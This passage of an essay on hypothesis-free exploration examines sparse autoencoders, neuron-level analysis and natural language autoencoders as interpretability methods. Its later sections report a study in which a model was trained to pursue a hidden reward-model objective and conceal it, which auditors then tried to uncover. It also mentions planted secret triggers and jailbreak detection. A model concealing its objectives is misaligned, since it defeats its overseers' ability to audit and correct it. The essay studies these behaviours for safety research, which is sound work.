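These authors all defend exploration that is hypothesis-free in the weak sense that nobody predicts a particular result, but none defends the strong sense, in which researchers assume nothing about what to record or what counts as similar. Steinle says he is interested in the ground between testing theories and "mindless fumbling" with an apparatus.

They disagree about the middle sense, in which no theory of the object guides the work. Colaço, Karaca, Beauchemin and Staley, and Feest and Devezer all allow such theories to guide exploration, so their accounts do not depend on this sense. Steinle comes closest to defending it, but notes that Ampère began to form theories within weeks. Franklin and Waters defend a version whose strength depends on what one takes the object to be. Spellman's group, for example, assumed a great deal about cells but almost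 nothing about any particular yeast gene.

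## The assumptions inside unsupervised searches of neural networks

Spellman's group could measure nearly every gene in yeast because biologists already had a list of yeast's genes. Nobody has such a list of the features in a neural network, so a researcher has to choose which units to look at.

Neurons are the obvious unit of study because researchers can read their activity directly, but in the early 2020s most researchers decided against using them because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the most famous example, a neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. If that is right, researchers have to untangle the activations before studying them, and they mostly use sparse autoencoders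 to do so.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that a researcher trains on the activations of the network she wants to study. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector *x* and computes a strength for every item in the dictionary:

*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *c*)

Training adjusts the numbers in the matrix *W* and the list of offsets *c*, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, uses the strengths to rebuild the activation vector:

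*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *zₘdₘ* + *b*

Here *dᵢ* is the direction that belongs to item *i*, *m* is the number of items, and *b* is another learned offset. Training also adjusts the directions, so as to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *zₘ*)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, usually called an L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. The directions all have length 1, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

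In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of typical size on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Each activation vector had 2,304 numbers, and each dictionary had 73,728 items, with an average of 80 to 320 active at once. Many recent designs limit the number of active items directly instead of using an L1 penalty. TopK, for example, keeps only the *k* largest strengths for each input, while JumpReLU learns a threshold for each item and sets any strength below it to zero.

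The loss has no term for French, sarcasm or any other concept, so the search is hypothesis-free in the weak sense that nobody predicts what the items will be. But the formula and the setup rest on substantial assumptions about what there is to find.

### What the search takes for granted

The decoder adds up directions, so the method assumes that a feature is a direction and that activations further along that direction contain more of the feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this with an alternative in which concepts are points and an activation vector is a mixture of the points nearest to it.

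The penalty assumes that few features are active at once. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, gives the usual reason, which is that all the text on the internet covers a vast number of concepts but a single sentence contains very few of them. This is plausible for topics such as bridges or chemistry, but less plausible for properties that every sentence has to some degree, such as formality.

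Before training starts, the researcher also chooses the number of items in the dictionary, the layer to examine, and the texts to run through the network. If she uses only newspaper articles, the dictionary is unlikely to include features that the network uses for computer code.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations of neural networks are theory-laden, and their main example is the sparse autoencoder. Like Andrews, they reject the theory-free ideal, which in this field is the hope of understanding networks in the networks' own terms. Anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder accepts the theory that features are sparse and correspond to directions. Anyone who chooses TopK or JumpReLU also accepts the conjecture that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that theory also affects how people frame the problem, choose among trained models and interpret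 the results.

This seems right, but the assumption that features are sparse directions is about how networks represent things in general, and it implies nothing about which things a particular network represents. A genome scan for depression similarly assumes a great deal about heredity and very little about depression. So a sparse autoencoder is nearly hypothesis-free, in the middle sense, about what one network represents, but not about how networks represent things in general. Sparsity alone may be only a statistical assumption, since people use the same method on photographs, but a researcher who claims that the items are features the network really uses has gone beyond statistics.

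### Why the penalty favours merged features

Let *a* and *b* be perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose a network uses *a* for words beginning with L and *b* for the word "lion", so *b* never occurs without *a*. The network's activation vector is *a* when it reads "lemon" and *a* + *b* when it reads "lion".

A dictionary containing *a* and *b* rebuilds both vectors exactly, and so does one containing *a* and the merged direction (*a* + *b*)/√2, where dividing by √2 makes the length 1. The two dictionaries therefore differ only in the penalty, shown here as the sum of the strengths.

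| Input | Items *a* and *b* | Items *a* and (*a* + *b*)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| "lemon" | 1 | 1 |
| "lion" | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The merged dictionary has a lower loss, although the network in this example keeps the two features separate. More text would not help, because the merged dictionary also has a lower loss on every further "lion". Designs that limit the number of active items have the same bias, since "lion" takes two items in the first dictionary and only one in the merged dictionary.

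A researcher who looked at the item for *a* would find it active on "lemon" and "lamp" but inactive on "lion", and might conclude that the network does not register the first letter of "lion". Researchers have found such gaps in real dictionaries and call them *feature absorption*.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes, where colour and shape are independent. A dictionary of six items can hold each colour and each shape, so a blue square needs two active items. A dictionary of nine can hold every combination, so a blue square needs only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary of combinations.

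To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It often split them into recognisable parts, such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person" for the Einstein direction. This is good evidence that the directions are not the smallest possible units, but weaker evidence that the network itself combines these parts. The second autoencoder is also trained to find sparse combinations, so it could split the Einstein direction even if the network treated Einstein as a single thing.

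### Shapes that a dictionary can miss

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out what each sparse autoencoder design assumes about the shape of a concept. With ReLU or JumpReLU, an item is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so these designs suit concepts that such a boundary can separate from everything else. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle and all need about the same number of directions. The paper presents this as a sparse autoencoder counterpart of Locatello's theorem.

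Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. Some clusters lay close to the origin, where no flat cut could isolate them. Each item was scored by how well it picked out one cluster, with 1 for a perfect match. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on a cluster that a flat cut could separate and at most 0.5 on one that it could not. In another test, the clusters spread over 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in a cluster only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

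Hindupur and colleagues built these clusters to break the assumptions, so the failures are not surprising. Their tests on trained networks are more informative. They trained small language models on sentences from an artificial grammar and looked for items that matched the parts of speech. SpaDE, a new design that groups activations by distance, had items that matched perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. The researchers do not claim that SpaDE is best in general, since it too makes an assumption, that distance separates concepts.

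Some concepts may not be directions. There is evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), dictionaries trained on points from a circle lowered their loss slightly by covering the circle with more and more items, each active on a short arc. The loss falls because the penalty for a point on a circle of radius 1, halfway between two neighbouring items an angle δ apart, is 1/cos(δ/2). This is 1.41 with four items around the circle, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. The reduction soon becomes very small, but in a dictionary of fixed size the extra items may take the place of rarer features.

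A researcher reading such a dictionary might see separate items for Monday, Tuesday and so on, with nothing to indicate that they form a circle. But Joshua Engels and colleagues found the circle in 2024 by looking at a cluster of weekday items in GPT-2, an early language model. They had to consider the items together, which the method does not do by itself.

### Different dictionaries from the same network

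A sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, which a researcher can change with one setting, the *seed*. If the assumptions and the data alone determined the features, the seed would make no difference.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their seed. They matched each item in one dictionary with its best counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) They found that 42 per cent of items were shared in a dictionary of about 32,000 for Pythia 160M, a small language model, but only 30 per cent in a dictionary of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B, a larger one. The threshold is quite generous, since the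 merged item for "lion" has a similarity of 0.707 to both *a* and *b*, and so would just pass as a match for either on the decoder side.

About 35 per cent of the items in a typical dictionary trained for the Pythia model appeared in none of the eight others trained for it. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. The older designs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK.

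Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked whether the unstable items matter. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 items each on GPT-2 and found that an item reappeared, on average, in about three quarters of the other runs. Most items reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. Because the unstable items were active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable one when comparing their importance. Removing the unstable items still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's predictions.

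They also found that unstable items from different runs occupied much the same region of the activations, although their individual directions differed. This resembles the round cloud of discs, which one can describe equally well with axes at any angle. When they made artificial data with known features in such a region, the autoencoders found the region but not the features. So an item that fails to reappear may reflect real features of the network that the method cannot single out, rather than noise.

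The size of the dictionary also matters. Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 items, on GPT-2 and moved items from larger ones into smaller ones. Some of these items improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so it had been missing something. Others repeated what it already contained, often in a more specific form. They suggest trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible, but it means that the number of features one finds depends partly on what one wants them for.

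In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, trained on different amounts of data, with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million activation vectors. A dictionary trained on 5 million vectors reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2 per cent of its items strictly matched items in the reference. With 50 million vectors, 29 per cent did. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will end up with the same items as the data grow. One condition is that only one set of items minimises the loss, ignoring their order. The results on seeds give some reason to doubt that this holds.

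The choice of texts also matters. In *FaithfulSAE* (2025), researchers tried to avoid depending on an outside collection, which can contain text unlike anything the language model would produce. Gerasimov and colleagues report that training on the model's own text made dictionaries more stable across random seeds. But this is still a choice of texts, and a search limited to what a network writes unprompted could miss features that appear only when it reads something unusual.

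### Random directions as a control

Korznikov and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a control like the one Chadwick used on the observers in Vienna. They trained ordinary dictionaries and *frozen* ones, in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. In one version the decoder's directions stayed fixed, and in another the encoder's did. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point.

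They then scored all the dictionaries on standard tests. One measured how well a language model could describe what activates an item. Sparse probing measured how well a single item could pick out texts with a given property, such as positive reviews. A third test measured whether changing items could edit one fact without disturbing others, such as making the network place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The frozen baselines scored 0.87 on descriptions against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing.

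These figures make the dictionaries look worse than they are. A direction in the soft-frozen version can turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Unlike Chadwick's control, which let no particles through, this one still allows much of the learning it was meant to rule out. Trained directions do better than random ones. When the decoder's directions were completely fixed, editing scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and a JumpReLU dictionary accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in the activations instead of 85 per cent.

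Sparse probing is the worst of the tests at telling trained dictionaries from ones with fixed directions. A BatchTopK dictionary (a variant of TopK) with completely fixed directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one, where guessing would give 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because some of the tens of thousands of items will match any given concept by chance. The engineers of Google Flu Trends had the same problem with 50 million search terms.

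In another experiment they made artificial activations so that they would know the true features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them. They also gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and sparsity. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and TopK found 43 per cent. The autoencoders found almost only the most common features. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200.

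This is the most worrying result, because the data satisfied the method's assumptions that features are directions and that few are active at once. Most of the designs still recovered almost none of the features, so a good reconstruction is poor evidence that a dictionary contains the features that produced the data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, probes and even some causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. The problem therefore affects targeted methods as well as unsupervised searches. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the day found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures,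 because the researchers had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for them. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against a specific alternative.

### The return to neurons

In late 2026 several researchers challenged the belief that individual neurons are hopelessly mixed.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on some of the original evidence for superposition in 2019, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that people had misread that evidence. It came largely from InceptionV1, an early image network in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. When Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with ordinary improvements to its design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular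 kinds of car, whereas superposition would suggest that they mix unrelated things together.

Cammarata also estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Many of the others seem to have gained more jobs by association. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

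Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on what counts as one job. Someone who had looked only at "iy" and "do it yourself" would have called them unrelated. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which accompanies Cammarata's essay, makes the same point about calling a neuron mixed. But the original finding also depended on researchers' idea of what is related.

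Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, studied what a neuron does instead of the inputs that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron may respond to both cat faces and car fronts, but if the two rarely appear together, later layers may easily distinguish them.

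There is also evidence that neurons are not too numerous to study. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons describe a network as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a large Qwen model each time it ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. This result also supports the conjecture that weak activity is rarely important, at least for neurons, but it comes from a single model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of one) fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Each neuron in a large model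 may therefore be easy to describe, but a single prediction still involves a great many of them.

A researcher who studies neurons has no dictionary size or seed to choose, because the network already fixes what the neurons are. This removes some of the assumptions in a sparse autoencoder but adds the assumption that the units engineers built into the network are also the units in which it represents things. People had treated this question as closed, but it is clearly open, and neither Cammarata's evidence nor Anthropic's seems enough to settle it.

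### Putting names to what the search finds

Whether the units are dictionary items or neurons, someone still has to work out what each one represents. There are far too many for people to read, so researchers usually ask a language model. Korznikov and colleagues used a common procedure. For each item, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o mini up to 15 of the passages that activated the item most strongly and asked for a short description. They then gave a second copy of the model the description, 50 passages that activated the item and 50 random ones that did not, and asked it to tell the two groups apart. The item's score was the proportion of passages the second copy classified correctly.

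Using a language model to label the items brings in existing vocabulary at the point where an unsupervised search seems most open. The model learned its words from people, so it describes each item with concepts that people already have. Suppose an item responds to passages in which a speaker is about to concede a point. English has no common word for this, so the model might label the item "polite language" or "words such as *but* and *although*". In Goodman's terms, these labels use entrenched predicates, and the item may follow a boundary that no entrenched predicate matches.

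The score is unlikely to show that a label is too broad. One of Paulo and Belrose's items responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The label "legal citations" would probably still have scored well, because few of the 50 random passages would have contained legal citations. A test would have to include citations from other courts to show that the label was too broad.

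A high score also does not show that an item is a stable feature of the network, since one high-scoring item had no close counterpart in a second dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues found that worse dictionaries can even score higher. When they chose training data for variety instead of at random, scores were higher in 79 per cent of comparisons, but the dictionaries reconstructed the activations less well.

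A procedure that examines only a unit's inputs misses the unit's effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" to what the model is about to write, whether the name belongs to the password-cracking program John the Ripper or to the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when this neuron is active does not mention John. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that appeared to have several unrelated jobs. In many of those cases it was detecting that the word "boat" would come next, which the tool missed because it used only earlier words.

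Wrong labels are easier to correct than wrong assumptions about shape. Someone can look again at a badly labelled item and choose a better label, but relabelling the dictionary will not separate two features that the method merged or recover one it never found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi include both problems under theory-ladenness, and add that some human theory is unavoidable in the labels because the explanations are for people.

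### Testing the assumptions

People who use these methods can reply that their assumptions are testable, unlike many theories. For example, the builders of Popper's counter machine could have built a second machine to search for other kinds of law and compared the two.

The most direct test is to intervene on the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that activations represent a property when one can read the property from them, removing it makes the network worse at tasks that depend on it, and inserting it makes the network treat an input as if it had the property. A researcher could subtract *a* from the activations for "lion" and ask the network which letter the word begins with. If it gets the letter wrong but still describes a large cat, it was representing the two features separately, and the merged item is misleading. However, she could do this only after thinking of first letters, so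 the test requires a concept named in advance. She would also need to compare the result with the effect of subtracting random directions of the same length, since the frozen dictionaries performed respectably at editing facts.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if they share an assumption. The two microscopes that showed the same dots in blood platelets were convincing because they relied on different physics. Two sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds both assume that features are sparse directions, so their agreement is no evidence for that assumption. Agreement between a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and a study of single neurons would be stronger evidence.

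Researchers can also test a method on data or networks whose structure they know. Artificial data are better at showing that a method fails than that it works. Korznikov and colleagues built theirs on the assumption that features are directions, so failure there is strong evidence against a design, while TopK's success with equally common features may not carry over to a network that represents things differently. Networks that people have understood by other means avoid this problem. Nobody designed the clock-face network to suit sparse autoencoders, and Nanda's study showed that it adds numbers using waves. If a dictionary for that network reconstructed the activations almost perfectly but did not reveal the waves, it would have missed the most important thing about the network.

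## Open-ended and targeted study of neural networks compared

Somebody who wants to check a dictionary for first letters or waves has to think of them beforehand. It is therefore worth asking what an open-ended search adds to a targeted one. The argument for searching without a target goes roughly like this:

1. A targeted test answers only about the concept it names.
2. Networks have some important properties that nobody has named.
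3. An unsupervised method can return properties that nobody has named.
4. So open-ended search can find important properties that targeted tests would miss.

A single test can detect only the concept it was designed for, so a probe for the carry in the clock-face network would never detect a wave. Researchers do often notice things they were not testing for, as Hubel and Wiesel did when a cell that had not responded to their dots fired at the edge of a slide. But these discoveries depend on luck and tend to be closely related to what is being tested. A researcher showing shapes to a cat may discover that a cell responds more strongly to a different shape, but is unlikely to discover how it responds to sounds.

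Whether networks have important properties that nobody has named depends on what "named" means. In *Position*, Kenny Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher cannot specify beforehand that it is the answer to her question, even if she is familiar with the concept. Everybody knows what surprise is, but an editor may not know whether it gets a headline more clicks. Unknown concepts in this sense plainly exist. The waves were one, even though mathematicians had known about Fourier transforms for two centuries. It is much less clear whether networks use important concepts that people have no words for.

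Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, has described a case between known and unknown, in which researchers can name a concept but cannot collect examples that isolate it. One network may output the answers that its internal representations mark as correct, while another outputs the answers that people already believe. The two behave alike whenever those answers match, so it is hard to collect the labelled texts that a probe would need to tell them apart. Marks estimated that only about 35 per cent of the expected value of interpretability lies in finding problems that nobody had anticipated, and most of the rest in cases like this one.

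An unsupervised method may well return an unknown concept, but it will return many others too. Reading descriptions of all 73,728 items in one of Korznikov's dictionaries, at a minute each, would take a person about seven months of full-time work, so researchers have to choose which items to examine. A researcher who picks whatever looks interesting will tend to pick what fits her existing ideas. Peng and colleagues recommend choosing by a rule instead, such as keeping the items that predict some outcome or that are active while the network performs some task. The researcher then decides what to ask without deciding the answer in advance, much as a geneticist can study depression without first choosing which genes to look at. As with Franklin's microarrays, including an unpromising candidate adds almost no work.

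Even if all three premises are true, they show only that open-ended search can find things that targeted tests miss. Researchers would have to compare methods to learn whether it also finds more than those that need fewer resources, such as reading the network's output or searching its training data.

### Concepts with names

Most of the careful comparisons so far have used concepts that researchers named in advance. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected sparse autoencoders to help with probing, especially when data are scarce or poor, because a dictionary of meaningful items would give a probe a useful inductive bias, leaving it fewer accidental patterns to fit. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, whether a headline ran on the front page, and whether one sentence follows from another.

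For each task, they recorded the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B at the end of each text and trained ordinary probes on them using five standard methods. They also trained probes on a dictionary's items, keeping only the 16 or 128 items whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a randomly chosen "yes" text above a randomly chosen "no" text, so guessing scores 0.5.

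If they had trained hundreds of dictionary probes and reported the best, some would have won by luck. So they imagined a researcher who picks a method for each task by its performance on one set of examples and then uses it on another set. They asked whether she would do better if her options included dictionary probes. With plenty of balanced data, she would have picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having the option would have made her results slightly worse on average.

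Kantamneni and colleagues also tested harder conditions, cutting the training set to as few as two examples, making one answer as rare as 5 per cent, and flipping up to half the labels at random. Dictionary probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. In eight further tasks, the researchers changed the texts after training, for example by translating them, and dictionary probes often performed worse than ordinary ones.

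Dictionary probes have the advantage that researchers can see what they rely on. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight dictionary items, one of which responded to materials for scientific experiments. When the researchers kept only the most relevant of the eight, the probe did slightly better on the altered texts (by 0.024). But they found that ordinary probes, used carefully, could reveal much the same problems in a data set.

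Wu and colleagues tested steering as well as detection in *AxBench* (2025), using 500 concepts and a smaller Gemma model. Steering means changing a network's activations so that its output includes some concept, such as making a travel question produce an answer about the Golden Gate Bridge. At detection, four simpler methods beat the sparse autoencoder, including an ordinary probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present. To score steering, they had a language model judge whether each answer was fluent and relevant and included the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt and further training on examples both worked better than steering with a dictionary item.

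Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebutted this. They found that sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference method, LoRA, a form of further training that needs little compute, when researchers used labelled examples to choose and describe the items. Much of the earlier failure therefore came from picking the wrong items. But choosing items this way is targeted work, and it gives up sparse autoencoders' advantage of not needing labels.

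The interpretability team at Google DeepMind chose a task that matters for safety, detecting requests with harmful intent. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also added instructions that make a harmful-looking request innocent, such as asking how many words it contains. The jailbreaks in the test examples did not appear in the training data.

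An ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the new examples. No single dictionary item matched it, although the best came close after the team retrained the dictionaries on chat conversations. Combinations of five or more items nearly matched the probe on familiar examples but transferred less well to new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The targeted study therefore surprised the team about their method, though not about the network.

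The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders because of this study and several others. Marks objected that the experiment does not test how well a dictionary splits activations into meaningful parts. Even a dictionary that did this perfectly might not produce probes that generalise better, because nobody has shown that classifiers built on a few meaningful concepts generalise better. Another reader suggested that a network may have its own category that agrees with "harmful intent" 98 per cent of the time. A probe trained on human labels will find the human category, while a dictionary may find the network's. This is a good objection if the aim is to understand the network's own categories, but an engineer who needs to block harmful requests wants the human one.

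### Concepts nobody had asked about

Peng and colleagues think these results are consistent with enthusiasm about sparse autoencoders, because the failures all involve acting on known concepts. They say the detection scores are poor because a dictionary reconstructs activations imperfectly, so a probe that uses it has less information than one that uses the activations themselves. This loss matters less in discovery. If a dictionary item misses half the headlines that mention protests, a researcher can still get the idea that protests matter and then check every headline herself.

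Their main example is generating hypotheses from text. Rajiv Movva, Peng and colleagues wanted to know what makes people click on a headline, and how the speeches of the two main American parties differ. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes their procedure in three steps. A sparse autoencoder turns each text into a short list of active items, and a statistical model picks the items that best predict the outcome. A language model then compares texts that strongly activate an item with texts that don't, and describes how they differ. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines phrased as instructions get more or fewer clicks.

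Peng and colleagues report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or counting words and phrases, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. This comparison is better evidence for open-ended search than a few striking examples would be.

Such a search needs fresh data for the same reason as the physicists' search at ATLAS. Suppose a researcher tests the 20 best items on a new set of headlines, and none of the items is related to clicks. She should still expect about one to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test. If she requires a result that would occur by chance only once in 400 tests, the chance that any of the 20 passes falls to 5 per cent or less.

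*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends training a sparse autoencoder on an outside collection of texts before anyone looks at the texts under study. The researcher then tests all the learned features at once with statistics designed for many comparisons, much as in a genome scan.

These searches use no theory of why people click, so they are nearly hypothesis-free about readers, in the middle sense. But they use the neural network as an instrument for reading texts, and their hypotheses are about people. Researchers have also used this kind of search to study networks themselves. Peng and colleagues describe a search that compared two versions of the language model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Researchers doing a targeted study would probably not have thought to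 build a probe for this ability.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to find out how a language model adds 36 and 59. One active feature stood for sums of something near 40 and something near 50, and another for a final digit of 5. Together they give 95. In another experiment, a feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, before the model wrote the second line, which ended with that word. The researchers confirmed that the model was planning ahead by changing the activations, which changed the rhyme. The studies targeted chosen behaviours but were open-ended about the mechanisms behind them.

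The distinction between known and unknown concepts seems right, but it does not show that sparse autoencoders are the best way to find unknown concepts in a network. As one reply to the DeepMind team's results pointed out, methods that need only a model's outputs may generate hypotheses just as well and cost less.

### Looking for a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people can discover something important about a network without being told what it is. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, one of the company's language models, to have a hidden objective. Teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it.

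The objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model's training text included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were silly, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate, and some were harmful, such as penalizing advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. An auditor might easily notice the chocolate, but to win she had to find out that the model was doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

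Sparse autoencoders helped auditors in this game, but they may not have revealed much about the network. In later experiments with AI auditors, a sparse autoencoder helped if it had been trained on the invented documents and failed if it had been trained on other text. It may therefore have worked as an elaborate way to search the training data. Marks acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had turned out to be a good alternative. He thought this counted against interpretability more than against sparse autoencoders in particular, since the task was easier to do without looking inside the network than he had realised.

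The audit was hypothesis-free only in the weak sense, because the auditors knew there was something to look for but not what the objective was. Someone auditing an ordinary model does not know whether there is anything to find, so she also has to decide when to stop.

### Descriptions in plain English

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that needs no dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of the network they wanted to study. One copy, the verbaliser, takes an activation vector *h* and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector, giving *ĥ*. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a good reconstruction, which they measure like this:

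score = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation vector. Always guessing the average would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The natural language autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Nothing in this formula requires the text to be in English, or to be true. When the researchers began with plain copies of the network, the verbaliser produced nonsense, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. So they first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They asked Opus to pick out the four or five features of a text that a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where the text stops, and suggested kinds of feature to consider, including grammar, genre, tone and logical dependencies. This preparation alone brought the score to between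 0.3 and 0.4. During the main training, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting from the style it had learned.

The method therefore assumes a rough theory of what language models represent, and that a network can describe its own activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information may be impossible to put into words. For instance, a network with a secret trigger planted in it may be unable to describe the trigger. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the method does not assume that features are sparse directions. Because the two methods rest on quite different assumptions, agreement between them is useful evidence.

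The researchers also had to choose a layer. They tried the method on the model with the hidden objective, using ordinary text without the invented documents. An AI auditor with this tool could read descriptions that called the model's odd behaviour an instance of known reward-model biases and sometimes named the Oxford study. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without seeing the training data, auditors with this tool found the hidden motivation 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools.

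This is the best evidence so far that an open-ended method can find something important inside a network that other methods miss. But the researchers had trained the verbaliser on a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had located the relevant feature there. Verbalisers trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor who did not know where the feature was might have picked the wrong layer. The auditors still failed at least 85 per cent of the time, and the tool did not help them find many more of the individual biases.

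Another result from the same experiment recalls the students and the gorilla. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse than those who could search only the part that contained the invented documents. Those with more data seemed to assume that the fault lay in the later stages of training, so they looked mainly there and missed the documents.

Verbalisers also produce false claims. One description of the couplet about the rabbit quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details, and that claims recurring at several neighbouring words were more reliable. They therefore recommend reading for themes. They could check accuracy only for claims about the text, because there is no record of the network's reasoning to compare other claims with.

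Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction does not show that a description is true. Suppose a verbaliser writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" may be enough for the reconstructor to work from, so the score might hardly change if the claim about softening bad news were false or left out. Šekrst and Geld place the method in what Reichenbach called the context of discovery, since its descriptions are hypotheses for somebody else to justify. This is not a problem when a researcher can run another test, but they point out that independent tests are hardest to find for hidden aims and deception, which people most want the method to detect.

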